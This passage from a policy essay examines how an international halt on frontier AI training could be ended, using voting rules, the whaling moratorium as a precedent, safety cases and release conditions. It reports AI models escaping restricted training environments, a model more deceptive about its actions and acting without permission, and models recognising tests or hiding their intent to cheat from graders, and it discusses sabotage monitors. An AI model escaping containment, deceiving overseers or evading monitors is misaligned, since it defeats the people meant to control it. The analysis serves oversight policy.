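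The proposal contains one possible source of evidence for ending the pause. The researchers suggest internationally governed "scientific preserves", where training-capable chips could run declared and transparent research. If that research included alignment experiments, governments could use the results, rather than elapsed time alone, to decide whether to end the pause after ten years.

### The Statement on Superintelligence and coordinated pausing

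Campaigners have moved from asking for a halt of fixed length to asking for one that lasts until certain conditions are met. An open letter of March 2023 called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The Statement on Superintelligence, which Bloomberg covered on 22 October in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), sets no length of time. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that would last until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will keep the work safe and under control, and until the public strongly supports going ahead. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the statement, includes the full text in its release *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026).

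The statement's signatories disagree about whether it calls for a ban. One presents it in Asia Times as a call for a global ban, in contrast to the temporary pause that campaigners wanted in 2023. Another, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, denies that it is a ban "or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and describes it as a demand for adequate safety measures. His description fits the first condition better than the second, because even if a developer convinced every scientist that its system was safe, the prohibition would still stand if the public didn't want superintelligence.

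The statement, which is short and was never meant to be a treaty, doesn't specify how many scientists make a consensus, whose public must agree, or who announces that both conditions have been met. A law based on it would have to specify all three.

Companies had an earlier scheme of their own to consider. Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated Pausing*, proposed five steps:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
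2. Each time a model fails a set of tests, its developer pauses certain research and development.
3. Other developers learn of the result and pause related work.
4. Researchers analyse the dangerous capability, and developers put adequate precautions in place.
5. Developers resume only once they have met certain safety thresholds.

This proposal is the closest to the conditional halt in the Heron example, because a test result on one model stops work at several companies. A false positive would also do the most immediate damage under this proposal. Analysing the capability in step four might expose a faulty test, but the five steps include no way to withdraw a mistaken result. If one company's model wrongly failed, its rivals would have to wait for precautions against a danger that didn't exist. The steps also leave open who confirms that developers have met the thresholds.

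### The five proposals compared

| Proposal | Who decides to end it | Release conditions | Default | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | Executive Council, by consensus | Suggested in the commentary; none in the treaty's articles | The halt continues | 12 months' notice, loss of large chip clusters, and possible force afterwards |
| Plan A by the AI Futures Project | The United States and China jointly | Confidence on both sides that their systems are safe | Joint regulation continues | Threat to destroy a defector's computing power |
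| Hardwired pause, as described in Mint | Not named | None; about ten years or more | Scarcity of training chips prolongs the pause | No formal terms; cooperation depends on verification |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Not named | Scientific consensus and public support | The prohibition continues | None |
| Coordinated pausing by Alaga and Schuett | Not named in the five steps | Certain safety thresholds | Developers stay paused | Not covered in the five steps |

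### A disagreement after three years

Suppose the MIRI treaty takes effect in January 2028, with only the United States and China on the Council. By January 2031, American officials believe that alignment research has succeeded, and they want to train larger models. Chinese officials think the evidence is too weak.

The first review meeting is now due. Every member country may attend, and most of them side with the United States, but the meeting has no power to end the halt. The United States proposes an amendment to the Council, but China withholds its agreement, so the amendment fails. The United States then persuades the Technical Body to raise the compute limit, but China vetoes the increase.

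China doesn't have to publish evidence or give reasons. In a dispute, the treaty gives a country five days to explain itself, but an unresolved dispute goes back to the Council, where China still has to agree to any decision. No court or independent panel can overrule it. The United States could withdraw, but it would have to surrender the chips it wanted to use.

The Council decides whether to end the halt, and either China or the United States can block that decision. Scher and colleagues see this as a strength because it protects the limits from short-term pressure to relax them. That holds if the sceptical government is right, but if it is mistaken, or benefits from its rival being held back, the same rule prolongs a halt that no longer has a purpose.

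If the countries had instead adopted the two conditions in the Statement on Superintelligence word for word, a disagreement between governments would no longer determine whether the halt ends, because the conditions depend on what scientists and the public think. If 70% of alignment researchers believed the problem was solved, the wording would allow the Americans to call that a broad consensus and the Chinese to call it a serious split.

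Public support would be just as hard to establish. In a poll the institute published with the statement, 64% of Americans thought superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable. A poll in one country isn't enough for a global agreement, and the American and Chinese publics might well answer differently.

Under the statement, nobody has a formal veto or the authority to declare the conditions met. A large minority of scientists or a hostile public could keep the prohibition in place without any vote. Even if both conditions clearly held, the statement wouldn't require governments to lift the prohibition, only allow them to, so they would still need a voting rule. The two texts would work better together, with an independent scientific panel reporting on the conditions and the Council obliged to vote on its report.

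### The case against a pause

Some critics think drafting these agreements is pointless because a pause would never hold. According to the Mint article, they argue that regulation is unlikely to be effective, and that the United States and China are too afraid of falling behind each other to sustain a pause even if one is possible in principle. The article responds that the two countries would deal with each other repeatedly, so a government that cheated for a quick gain could lose more when the agreement collapsed. That response depends on good monitoring and patient leaders, and the article acknowledges that the leaders may not be patient enough.

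Amodei has two other reasons for rejecting a pause besides his worry about authoritarian states. In a passage that Lifland quotes, he says that AI has great benefits and that he believes "it is possible to build AI safely".

The worry about authoritarian states applies most strongly to a pause by one country. The MIRI treaty, Plan A and the hardwired pause all aim to bind China too, so critics who raise this worry against them have to argue that China would cheat or refuse to sign. The objection that a halt delays AI's benefits gets stronger the longer the halt lasts. All three proposals would let people keep using existing models, which reduces the loss, but a treaty with no end date could still postpone medical and scientific advances for decades.

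Amodei's confidence about safety probably matters most of the three, because it determines how long a halt would need to be. Lifland expects many years of slowdown, which he argues would outlast the American lead over China and so would probably require an international deal. Scher and colleagues are more cautious still. They accept that five years might reduce the risk substantially, but they would prepare for a much longer halt in case that wasn't enough, reasoning that leaders could shorten it later. Under the voting rules they propose, however, both the United States and China would have to agree to shorten it.

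Amodei instead proposes slowing development without stopping it, chiefly through a waiting period before new models can be used in AI research. Lifland and his colleagues estimate, with high uncertainty, that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. That is far too little if they are right about how much time safety research needs, but if Amodei is right, a short delay that ends automatically avoids the deadlock that the MIRI treaty could produce.

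He writes that if Anthropic ever came to believe it couldn't build AI safely, "we would stop". The passage doesn't mention what would persuade the company to start again.

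## Why a halt can be harder to end than to start

Under the MIRI draft treaty, either China or the United States could keep a halt going alone. A larger council would not have to give any single country that power, but a small group of countries could still have it. The minimum size of that group depends on the majority needed for a decision and on whether the halt continues or ends by default if the council doesn't reach one.

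### Forty members and eleven votes

Suppose an AI agreement has 40 members and requires 30 votes either to impose a halt or to lift one. Once a halt begins, 11 members can keep it in place, even if the other 29 are ready to resume training.

Now change only the default, so that the halt lapses after a year unless 30 members vote to renew it. Any 11 members can then end the halt by refusing to renew it, even if the other 29 still think it necessary. With *N* members and a required majority of *q*, the smallest group that can block a decision is

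$$b = N - q + 1$$

which gives 11 in both cases. The voting rule fixes how many members can block a decision, and the default fixes what they gain by blocking it.

Political scientists call the outcome that follows a failed vote the *reversion point*. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) studies its effect when one person or committee controls what goes to a vote. In one of the paper's examples, an Oregon school board proposes a budget, and if voters reject it, the district falls back on an amount based roughly on its 1916 spending, raised by 6% a year. The worse this fallback is for the voters, the larger the budget they will accept to avoid it.

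The same reasoning applies to the terms of a restart. On a scale from 0 (a complete halt) to 10 (unrestricted training), suppose the eleventh most cautious of the 40 members would ideally choose 4 and dislikes a departure in either direction equally. A proposal to relax the halt can pass without the ten members who are more cautious, but it needs this member's vote. If the halt continues when a vote fails, the member compares each proposal with 0 and will accept anything up to 8, so a chair who wants as much training as possible can propose 8 and win. If the fallback were 2, the same member would accept no more than 6. A strict default can therefore help someone who wants to allow much more training, provided that person controls what is proposed.

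A halt is even harder to end when each decision becomes the default for the next. Dziuda and Loeper (2010), in *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo*, found that this increases conflict and makes outcomes respond less to changed conditions. Even members with very similar preferences can behave as if they strongly disagreed. For example, a government might think a modest relaxation is safe this year but vote against it because restoring the old limit would take 30 votes.

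The political scientist George Tsebelis uses the term *veto player* for anyone whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. He argues that change gets harder as the number of veto players grows and their preferences diverge. No single member of the 40-country agreement is a veto player, but each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council is one. If the Council imposes sanctions with no end date, it needs a second resolution to lift them, and any permanent member can block that resolution. The lawyer David Caron called this power the *reverse veto* in 1993, three years into the Council's sanctions on Iraq. It allows one permanent member to keep a measure in force after most members have stopped supporting it.

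### The whaling moratorium

The International Whaling Commission imposed a halt in 1982 and has never lifted it. The Commission sets catch limits in a binding document called the Schedule. Under the whaling convention, reproduced in Overheid.nl's *Verdrag tot regeling van de walvisvangst* (1946), ordinary decisions need a simple majority of those voting, while changes to the Schedule need three quarters of those voting.

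On 23 July 1982, members of the International Whaling Commission voted 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to stop commercial whaling from 1986. The proposal needed 24 of the 32 votes cast, so it would have failed if two supporters had switched sides. EBSCO's *International Whaling Ban Goes into Effect* records strong objections from the eight nations that still had whaling industries.

One stated reason for the pause in commercial whaling was that the data were too uncertain for the available methods to produce safe catch limits (Hammond and Donovan, 2024, *The Revised Management Procedure Of The International Whaling Commission*). That reason suggested a temporary measure, and so did the wording of the rule. The International Whaling Commission's *Amendments to the Schedule* set commercial catch limits at zero for 1986 "and thereafter", and committed the Commission to assess the effects "by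 1990 at the latest" and to "consider modification" of the rule. But the Commission only had to consider a change by the deadline, and if it then did nothing, the limits would stay at zero.

In 1990 the International Whaling Commission still had no agreed method for setting catch limits other than zero. Its Scientific Committee spent more than eight years developing one, the Revised Management Procedure, which explicitly allows for uncertainty when calculating limits. *Resolution 1994-5* (1994) records that members had already accepted a draft specification. The Commission adopted the procedure in 1994, and Animal People's *Whales for missiles* (1994) described the Commission as "perhaps less than a year away from ending the moratorium".

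But members had also agreed that whaling could not resume without an inspection system. The International Whaling Commission's *Resolution on the Revised Management Scheme* (2000) lists three unfinished pieces of work:

- an effective scheme of observation and inspection
- arrangements to keep total catches within the limits
- the writing of the whole system into the Schedule

According to the International Whaling Commission's *The 'moratorium'*, delegates in 2001 had still not settled how many international observers to require, how to track ships, how often crews should report their catches or who would pay.

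In 2004 the chair of the International Whaling Commission proposed a package for ending the moratorium on commercial whaling. The zero catch limits would end on a set date, but for perhaps the first five years countries could hunt commercially only in waters under national jurisdiction. Observers would sail on most boats, and inspectors would compare the DNA of whale meat on sale with a register of legal catches. Some governments found these checks too weak. Some also objected to any link between completing the inspection system and lifting the moratorium, so the whaling nations could have met every technical condition and still had no assurance that whaling would resume. In 2005 Japan proposed its own version, which would have lifted the moratorium, and lost by 23 votes to 29. A year later the working group reported an impasse.

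In its last attempt, in September 2018, Japan proposed creating a Sustainable Whaling Committee to recommend catch limits for healthy whale populations and letting a simple majority change the Schedule. The text from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs would have committed the Commission to set limits at its next meeting, in 2020. The ministry argued that a cautious catch-limit procedure already existed and that Japan had been negotiating for over 30 years. India suggested a two-thirds majority as a compromise. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *67th Meeting of the International Whaling Commission (IWC67)* (2018) gives the vote on Japan's proposal as 27 in favour and 41 against, with two abstentions.

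Barnett (2018) reports in *Japan's commercial whaling bid rejected by IWC* that Japan's vice-minister for fisheries had threatened that Japan would leave the International Whaling Commission if there was no progress towards commercial whaling. Japan announced its withdrawal in December 2018, left on 30 June 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters the next day. It gave up its Antarctic hunt and said it would calculate catch limits by the Commission's method, which the Commission had never put into use.

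### Rule, values or distrust?

The three-quarters rule did not decide the votes of 2005 or 2018, though it is an obvious explanation for the moratorium's long life. Japan's side won 23 votes in 2005 and 27 in 2018, short of the 27 and 35 needed for a simple majority. The rule may have mattered more in 2006, when the Commission adopted a declaration that Japan and others had proposed on "normalizing" its functions. A declaration needs only a simple majority, so the whaling side apparently had one for a while. Japan's proposal for a small coastal hunt still failed at the same meeting.

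The default probably mattered more. In 2018 members also voted 40 to 27 for a declaration that reaffirmed the moratorium, a majority of just under 60%, well short of three quarters. If the zero limits had expired unless three quarters of voters renewed them, the same 27 governments could have ended the moratorium that week by voting against renewal. Under that rule, some governments might have voted differently, and both sides would have recruited allies with it in mind. Still, the default decided the outcome because neither side had enough support to change the Schedule.

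Many governments wanted to keep the catch limits at zero because of their values, and for some of them the pause was never really about data. A speaker at a hearing in the US Congress (1982) described an end to all commercial whaling as a long-standing US goal. The UK government opposes all whaling except limited hunting by aboriginal communities (*The International Whaling Commission*). The membership also changed, from 37 countries taking part in the 1982 vote to 70 in 2018. The 2018 declaration called for whale populations to recover to their pre-industrial levels.

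Another vote at the 2018 meeting supports this explanation. Members approved new rules for aboriginal subsistence hunts by 58 to 7, well above the required three quarters, and allowed quotas to renew automatically under certain conditions. The three-quarters requirement did not prevent agreement when most countries on both sides accepted the purpose of the hunt.

Governments also had reasons to distrust the whalers. Norway, Peru, Japan and the Soviet Union had lodged formal objections, which exempted them from the moratorium. Japan later withdrew its objection but kept hunting under permits for scientific research, and in 2014 the International Court of Justice found that its scientific aims did not justify the numbers it killed in the Antarctic. In 2018 the European Union complained that the Commission had no clear way to enforce compliance. This distrust explains much of the long argument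 over inspection, but not why some governments refused to tie a restart to the completion of an inspection system. Their refusal is easier to understand if they opposed commercial whaling itself.

The purpose of an AI halt could change in the same way. Governments might impose it because nobody can control the most capable systems, then keep it because it protects jobs. Evidence that the systems had become safe would then persuade few of the members blocking a restart.

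### Should a halt be hard to end?

There is a good argument for making a halt hard to end. Governments that wait too long lose the benefits of better AI during the delay, but they can still end the halt later. If they restart training too early and lose control of a system, they may never be able to correct the mistake. Suppose such a disaster would be a thousand times as bad as another year's delay, and that a year's work would remove the danger. Restarting now would then make sense only if the chance of disaster were below one in a thousand.

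Requiring a large majority is a crude way to demand that much confidence. If each of the 40 governments correctly judges whether a restart is safe 60% of the time, and their errors are independent, the chance that 21 or more wrongly vote for a dangerous restart is about 7%. The chance that 30 or more do is less than one in 100,000.

However, requiring a high majority can also block a safe restart. A simple majority approves a safe restart about 87% of the time, but a group that needs 30 votes approves it only about 4% of the time. A high majority works much better when members have good evidence. If each government judges correctly 80% of the time, 30 or more approve a safe restart in about 84% of cases. If governments all rely on the same faulty report, their errors are no longer independent, and a high majority protects less than calculated here.

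The strongest argument against making a halt hard to end is that governments will anticipate the difficulty when they vote on whether to start one. A government that wants a halt of two years, but not ten, has a reason to vote against any halt if it expects 11 other members to keep it going for ten. A rule meant to make a halt last could therefore stop governments from imposing one, even when 30 of them would have accepted a shorter halt.

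Governments can also leave an agreement. Iceland left the Whaling Commission in 1992, rejoined in 2002 with an objection to the moratorium, and resumed whaling in 2006. Japan's departure did limited damage to the moratorium, partly because Japan stopped hunting in the Antarctic. A country with a large supply of chips could do far more harm by leaving an AI halt, since one dangerous system might affect everyone.

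The 1982 whaling vote is some evidence that countries will accept a halt that is hard to lift. They imposed the moratorium knowing that lifting it would take a three-quarters majority. But most of the countries with whaling industries opposed it, and each could legally exempt itself by filing a formal objection. An AI halt would need the consent of the few countries that can train frontier models, so their fear of being trapped in it matters more than the other members' fears.

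### Three remedies

In the table's example, the 40 members imposed the halt by 30 votes to 10, and all of them vote again on whether to end it. The last column shows how many of the original supporters would have to change sides for the halt to end.

| Rule for ending the halt | Members needed to keep it | Members needed to end it | Supporters who must change sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continues unless 30 vote to lift | 11 | 30 | 20 |
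| Continues unless 27 (two thirds) vote to lift | 14 | 27 | 17 |
| Continues unless 21 vote to lift | 20 | 21 | 11 |
| Lapses unless 30 vote to renew | 30 | 11 | 1 |

**Equal majorities** help only if the number of votes required is low. Requiring 30 votes both to impose a halt and to lift it produces the deadlock in the first row. If each decision required 21 votes, a small minority could no longer hold up a restart. But 21 countries could also impose a halt on 19 unwilling ones, and if the United States or China were among the 19, the halt might fail at once. Training could also stop and restart repeatedly if a few governments kept changing their minds.

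A **lower majority for lifting** a halt prevents a small group from prolonging it, while still requiring broad consent to impose one. In the example, imposing a halt would still take 30 votes, and lifting it would take 21. India's suggestion in 2018 moved in this direction, although Japan's 27 votes would still have fallen short of the 46 needed for two thirds of the votes cast.

This remedy has its own weaknesses. IKAN, a group campaigning against Japan's plan, warned that a simple majority would intensify the race to gather votes, and mentioned criticism that Japan used development aid to buy them. An AI company's home government could similarly court countries with no AI industry. A mistaken decision to lift the halt would also be hard to undo, because 21 countries could lift it but restoring it would take 30. To address this, an agreement could bring the restrictions back automatically,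 as the snapback clause in the Iran nuclear deal was designed to do.

**Delegation to a technical body** would take part of the decision away from governments, but only if the body's findings had legal consequences. In the whaling case, scientists produced a method for setting catch limits that the Commission accepted, but their work had no automatic effect and the moratorium stayed in place. For an AI halt, a positive report might end the halt after 60 days unless 30 members voted to keep it. Under that rule, 11 members could let the restart go ahead.

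Delegating the decision to another body can also move the political fight there. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Japan at the International Whaling Commission* predicted that Japan's reform might shift the dispute from the full Commission to the new committee, which would need a simple majority if it couldn't reach consensus. IKAN objected that the committee would exclude anti-whaling countries. Appointments to an AI panel would probably provoke similar disputes, especially if most of the qualified experts worked for the companies that wanted to resume training.

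A drafter could combine delegation with a lower majority. The halt would continue by default. Lifting it would normally take 30 votes, but only 21 once an independent panel had found that the release conditions were met. Eleven governments could no longer block a restart that the panel considered safe, but the panel could not restart training by itself. The countries able to train frontier models would have to accept the panel before the halt began, when none of them knew which side its findings would favour.

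## What has to be shown before training resumes

An independent panel can rule on release conditions only if the agreement states them. The drafters have to decide how much risk they will accept and what evidence would show that the risk is that low. The first is a question of values and the second is mostly technical, but people tend to argue about both at once.

### How much risk justifies a restart

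Suppose the panel puts the probability that further training is dangerous at *p*. Let *H* be the cost of lifting the halt when the danger is real, and *D* the cost of keeping it for another year when there is no danger. Lifting has an expected cost of *pH*, and keeping the halt has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*D*. The panel should lift the halt when

$$pH < (1-p)D, \quad \text{which means} \quad p < \frac{D}{D+H}$$

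With *H* at 99 and *D* at 1, the panel should lift the halt only if the probability of danger is below 1%. This limit depends only on the ratio of *H* to *D*. If *H* were 9 and *D* still 1, the limit would be 10%.

Two officials who read the same evidence might put the danger at 3% and 5%. If both set *H* at 99, both will keep the halt, and if both set it at 9, both will lift it. Their different estimates of the danger don't affect the decision in either case, but they would reach opposite decisions if one set *H* at 99 and the other at 9.

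Real estimates of *p* differ by more than this. Amodei is far more confident than Lifland that developers can build AI safely. Testing can narrow that gap, but no test can measure how bad a loss of control would be. It might mean a cyberattack whose damage companies repair within months, or human extinction, and anyone who counts future generations will set *H* higher still. *D* varies almost as widely. It is large for a patient waiting for a new drug or a government that fears a rival, and small for someone content with today's models. Much of the argument about whether the evidence is good enough is therefore about *H* and *D*, and evaluators have no special authority on either. Governments could set the acceptable probability in the agreement and leave the panel to estimate *p*.

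A 1% limit also requires a lot of testing. To rule out a failure rate of 1% with 95% confidence, testers need 299 independent trials in a row without a failure. The failure rate is often the only part of the risk that anyone can measure, though it is not the same as the probability of a disaster.

### Separate levels for stopping and restarting

Suppose Heron's agreement also stopped training whenever a monitor missed more than 10 out of 100 planted acts of sabotage, and let training resume as soon as a test showed 10 misses or fewer. A monitor that really misses 10% would fail about 42% of its tests by chance. Training would stop and start repeatedly even though the monitor had not changed.

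The drafters can prevent this by setting the restart level below the trigger level. If training resumes only after a test with five misses or fewer, the same monitor has about a 6% chance of passing by luck. If a test finds six to ten misses, an existing halt continues, and so does training that is already running. A thermostat avoids constant switching in the same way, by turning the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21. The method works only for quantities that can improve, such as a monitor's miss rate or the estimated risk. Heron's capability won't decline, so a lower capability level for restarting would make the halt permanent.

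The decision rule gives a similar result if each stop or restart has its own cost, *S*, for idle chips, new inspections and interrupted work. Governments should then stop training when *pH* exceeds (1 − *p*)*D* + *S*, and resume it when (1 − *p*)*D* exceeds *pH* + *S*. The two levels are

$$p_{\text{stop}} = \frac{D+S}{D+H}, \qquad p_{\text{restart}} = \frac{D-S}{D+H}$$

With *H* at 99, *D* at 1 and *S* at 0.5, training stops above 1.5% and resumes below 0.5%. This calculation counts the full loss from switching against a single year, so the gap could be narrower if governments expected a halt or resumption to last longer.

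Setting the risk level for resuming training below the level that halts it treats developers unequally. A developer whose risk is 1%, between the two levels, may keep training if it has never crossed the upper one, while a rival at 1% that has crossed it must wait. There is some reason for this, since the rival's risk has already risen too high once, but the rival will still have a reasonable complaint.

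### Safety cases

A developer could present its evidence to the panel as a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries used them long before AI developers became interested in them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also applies the idea to development, including training, and counts a system as safe enough if it poses no unacceptable risk. Someone still has to decide what risk is unacceptable, and that again depends on *H* and *D*.

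For Heron's successor, the main claim might be that training it under the new monitor carries less than a 1% chance of disaster. The developer would support this with smaller claims: the monitor catches nearly all sabotage, staff respond in time, the model can't disable the monitor, and thieves can't copy the weights. Each claim needs its own evidence. A reviewer can then look for the weakest claim, since even an excellent monitor does little good if the model can switch it off. Because the developer chooses the argument and the evidence, the panel should also pay someone to argue against the developer's case.

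On 28 September 2026, during its second pause, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a full safety case, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star". It doubted that AI developers could match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unprecedented complexity. OpenAI resumed training three days later. By 18 November, it reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to release.

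The September guidelines would have several senior managers, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, review each case, and would let any one of them veto the run, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. Managers responsible for a run would also answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. The veto would be a strict condition for resuming a stopped run, but all of the reviewers would work for the company that wants to train the model. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, isn't sure the guidelines would be enough, though he thinks fully implementing them would put the industry "miles ahead" of current practice.

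The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the safety cases apply only to reinforcement learning. But Pachocki argues in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that pretraining creates the hard-to-predict capabilities and that later methods mostly draw them out. If he is right, a safety case that begins with reinforcement learning comes after the step most likely to produce unexpected capabilities. A halt on frontier training would also need a safety case before pretraining.

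### Five kinds of release condition

The most common condition is that a developer has safeguards matched to the capability that caused concern. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards before deployment for a model with "High" capability. For a model that reaches "Critical", it also requires them during development. The best evidence comes from people or models trying to defeat the safeguards. A developer can also test them by replaying an old incident. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, OpenAI reran its July escape against its new monitoring system and found that an alert would have come about 30 minutes after the models first got out, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. During the September incident, the monitors flagged the real breach within 15 minutes. That is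 stronger evidence than the replay, because engineers could have designed the system around the July attack after studying it.

Developers have to produce much of this evidence, since they control the models, but outsiders can choose the attacks. A developer that runs its own tests can keep retesting until it passes. A monitor that really catches 93% of sabotage has about a 29% chance of reaching Heron's pass mark of 95 in a single test of 100 acts, and about a 64% chance if the developer gets three tries. The agreement should therefore limit retests and count the failures. It should also keep the test questions secret. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*, similarly suggests public thresholds and classified tests for government reviews before release.

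**Evidence that the model is aligned** is harder to get. OpenAI found evidence of misalignment in GPT-6.1 Astra, which it decided not to release in September. According to the Wall Street Journal report that Mowshowitz quotes, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done, and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. So a model can fail alignment tests, and a newer model can do worse than an older one. A pass gives the panel weaker evidence, because the model may have recognised the test. Under OpenAI's guidelines, developers would track this awareness and block a run if it gets too high.

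Outside evaluators could produce better evidence if they had access to the model's reasoning and training history as well as its answers. OpenAI gives the example of a model that writes down its intention to cheat, which is easier to monitor than one that doesn't. A developer can accidentally spoil this evidence if its automated graders see the model's reasoning and penalise bad intentions, because the model may learn to stop writing them down. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI would hide the reasoning from the graders to prevent this. Retraining creates a similar problem. OpenAI hopes to use GPT-6.1 Astra's base model for further reinforcement learning, which is sensible, but a developer that retrains until a model passes may end up with one that is only good at the tests.

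Before lifting a halt, governments may also require **security for the weights and the training systems**. A stolen copy can run without safeguards, and so can a model that escapes its training environment. The most convincing evidence of security against theft would come from a long simulated attack by an intelligence agency or an experienced security firm. To check for possible escapes, OpenAI now continuously runs break-out tests like those run before its October restart, including attempts to contact agents that should be isolated.

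The easiest way to game a security test is to narrow its scope. In July, OpenAI's models got out through a flaw in an internal service that supplied software packages, so a test of only the main training computers could have missed the flaw. OpenAI now recommends attacking every service a model could touch during training. Security can also get worse after a good result, as happened with the configuration error in September. A panel should want repeated tests, along with records that neither the staff nor the model can alter.

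No single developer can meet a condition that requires **verifying that others comply**. Anthropic dropped an earlier pledge to stop training at a threshold unless it was certain of safety, and Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that fear of competitors was part of the reason. Governments have the same fear. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend faster work on verification technology so that parties who distrust each other can reach agreements.

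Verification may become harder once training resumes. During a complete halt, inspectors only have to find out whether large training runs are taking place. Afterwards, they have to tell a run with adequate safeguards from one without them, which means looking inside the developer's systems. The inspectorate could test itself by having a government hide a small run and seeing whether inspectors find it. A country could still appear to comply by opening its known data centres to inspectors while training elsewhere. It could also refuse inspections to keep its rivals from training, so the agreement should not let a country benefit from a verification failure it caused.

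The broadest condition is **social readiness**. In *Our principles*, OpenAI expects periods when it will have to work with governments and other developers to solve serious "alignment, safety, or societal problems" before going further. Fist and colleagues want technologies that help society withstand and recover from disruption by AI. Evidence might include emergency exercises at hospitals and power companies, or the share of essential services that have fixed the software flaws a new model can find. Public authorities and the operators of those services would have to supply this evidence.

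Social readiness is the easiest condition to abuse, because someone who wants to prolong the halt can always name another institution that isn't ready. A government could also declare the country ready when it has only published a plan. Requiring a short list of defences against the danger that prompted the halt would limit both problems. Questions such as how to share the wealth from AI are important, but a technical panel can't answer them, and making training wait for the answers could prolong the halt indefinitely.

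Whatever the conditions for resuming training, a developer that games them should still be held responsible even if it passes. Amodei argues, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, that complying with AI legislation should not protect companies from liability when they fail to take reasonable care. If the same rule applied to restarts, a developer would have a reason to report a weakness that the official test had missed.

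### Altman and Brockman's evolving limit

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. They also proposed that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each successive capability threshold. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* quotes both principles. The limits could rise in stages as confidence in safety grows and as people themselves become more capable. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI connects the limits to preserving individual agency and freedom as well as preventing accidents.

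Under this scheme every threshold has a release condition, so no single decision permits unlimited training. The proposal also requires more than alignment. Altman and Brockman argue that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. If people don't understand a system, it is difficult for them to establish that it reliably does what they want. They would have to establish this first, even if a critic could argue that such a system doesn't need to be controlled.

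Measuring AI "relative to people" creates a loophole. If people count as more capable when they work with AI assistants, each new model raises the human standard and makes the next one easier to justify. The drafters would have to decide whether to measure people with or without AI. Altman says the details "will matter a lot", and he expects monitorability and alignment to be the immediate constraints.

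Eight days earlier, Pachocki had made his more concrete proposal, to tie a shared limit to a monitoring milestone. He put GPT-3.5 at a log-perplexity of about 0.99 on OpenAI's main test data and GPT-4 at about 0.91. Groundbreaking results in mathematics began at about 0.76. He warned that as models approach the unknown lowest possible score, smaller improvements will correspond to larger gains in intelligence. Evenly spaced limits would then permit bigger and bigger jumps in intelligence, so drafters would need to set successive limits closer together.

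Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers perplexity a good candidate for one of several measures. Someone also has to assess the safeguards at each stage, which OpenAI accepts will take judgment. The joint standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up by early 2027 might do this. But its founders would be among the companies asking to proceed, so it would need independent members to be credible.

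### Safeguards for models that nobody may train

A strict halt can prevent developers from collecting the evidence needed to end it. If developers may not train a model stronger than Heron, they can't test safeguards on one. Theory may not provide that evidence. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* argues that researchers can't predict every problem from principles and have to learn from real systems.

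The problem is smaller than it first appears because Heron already exists, and a halt on training need not stop researchers from testing safeguards on it, in isolation, for as long as they like. They could also weaken the monitor instead of strengthening the model. If a monitor built from a much less capable model still catches Heron's sabotage, a better monitor has some chance of catching sabotage by a stronger model. Fist and colleagues would encourage companies to move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes further automation safer, much of which can use existing models.

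Such tests can't reveal abilities that Heron lacks. Pachocki writes of the next range of perplexity, "I don't know what those capabilities will be", and adds that developers may not be testing for them today. Smaller training runs, which OpenAI relied on in August, have the same weakness. They are useful for screening, since a safeguard that fails on a small model will probably fail on a large one, but success on a small model is much weaker evidence that the safeguard will work on a large one.

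Another answer is to permit training one small step at a time. The panel could let a developer train slightly beyond Heron, stop at an agreed point and test the partly trained model before continuing. OpenAI already recommends using partly trained models to attack its own training systems. If new abilities appear gradually, the developer should see warning signs while the model is still close to one that people understand, but even a small step may be dangerous if they appear suddenly.

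A licensed research exemption goes further by allowing a few isolated projects to train above the limit. The MIRI treaty and the hardwired pause both allow for something similar. If isolation has a 90% chance of containing a dangerous model, the expected harm from being wrong falls from 99 to 9.9. With *D* still at 1, the acceptable probability of danger then rises from 1% to about 9%. A project could therefore be worth licensing even when a general restart isn't justified.

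That calculation depends heavily on the 90% figure, which the escapes of 2026 do little to support. An exemption would also attract developers who want a head start, because almost any training run can produce some safety research. The licence should go to a project that can't sell the model. It should require the project to share its safety findings with every member, and prevent any company from getting the weights when the project ends.

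Tests on existing models should come first, since they cost little and add little danger. Training slightly stronger models is the next best choice, as long as the results on Heron remain good. Exemptions for much stronger models make sense only if the remaining questions can't be answered any other way, and the panel should apply the risk limit to each exemption before training starts. If even an isolated project exceeds that limit, the halt has to continue until researchers find a safer way to answer those questions.

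## Expiry dates and fixed review periods

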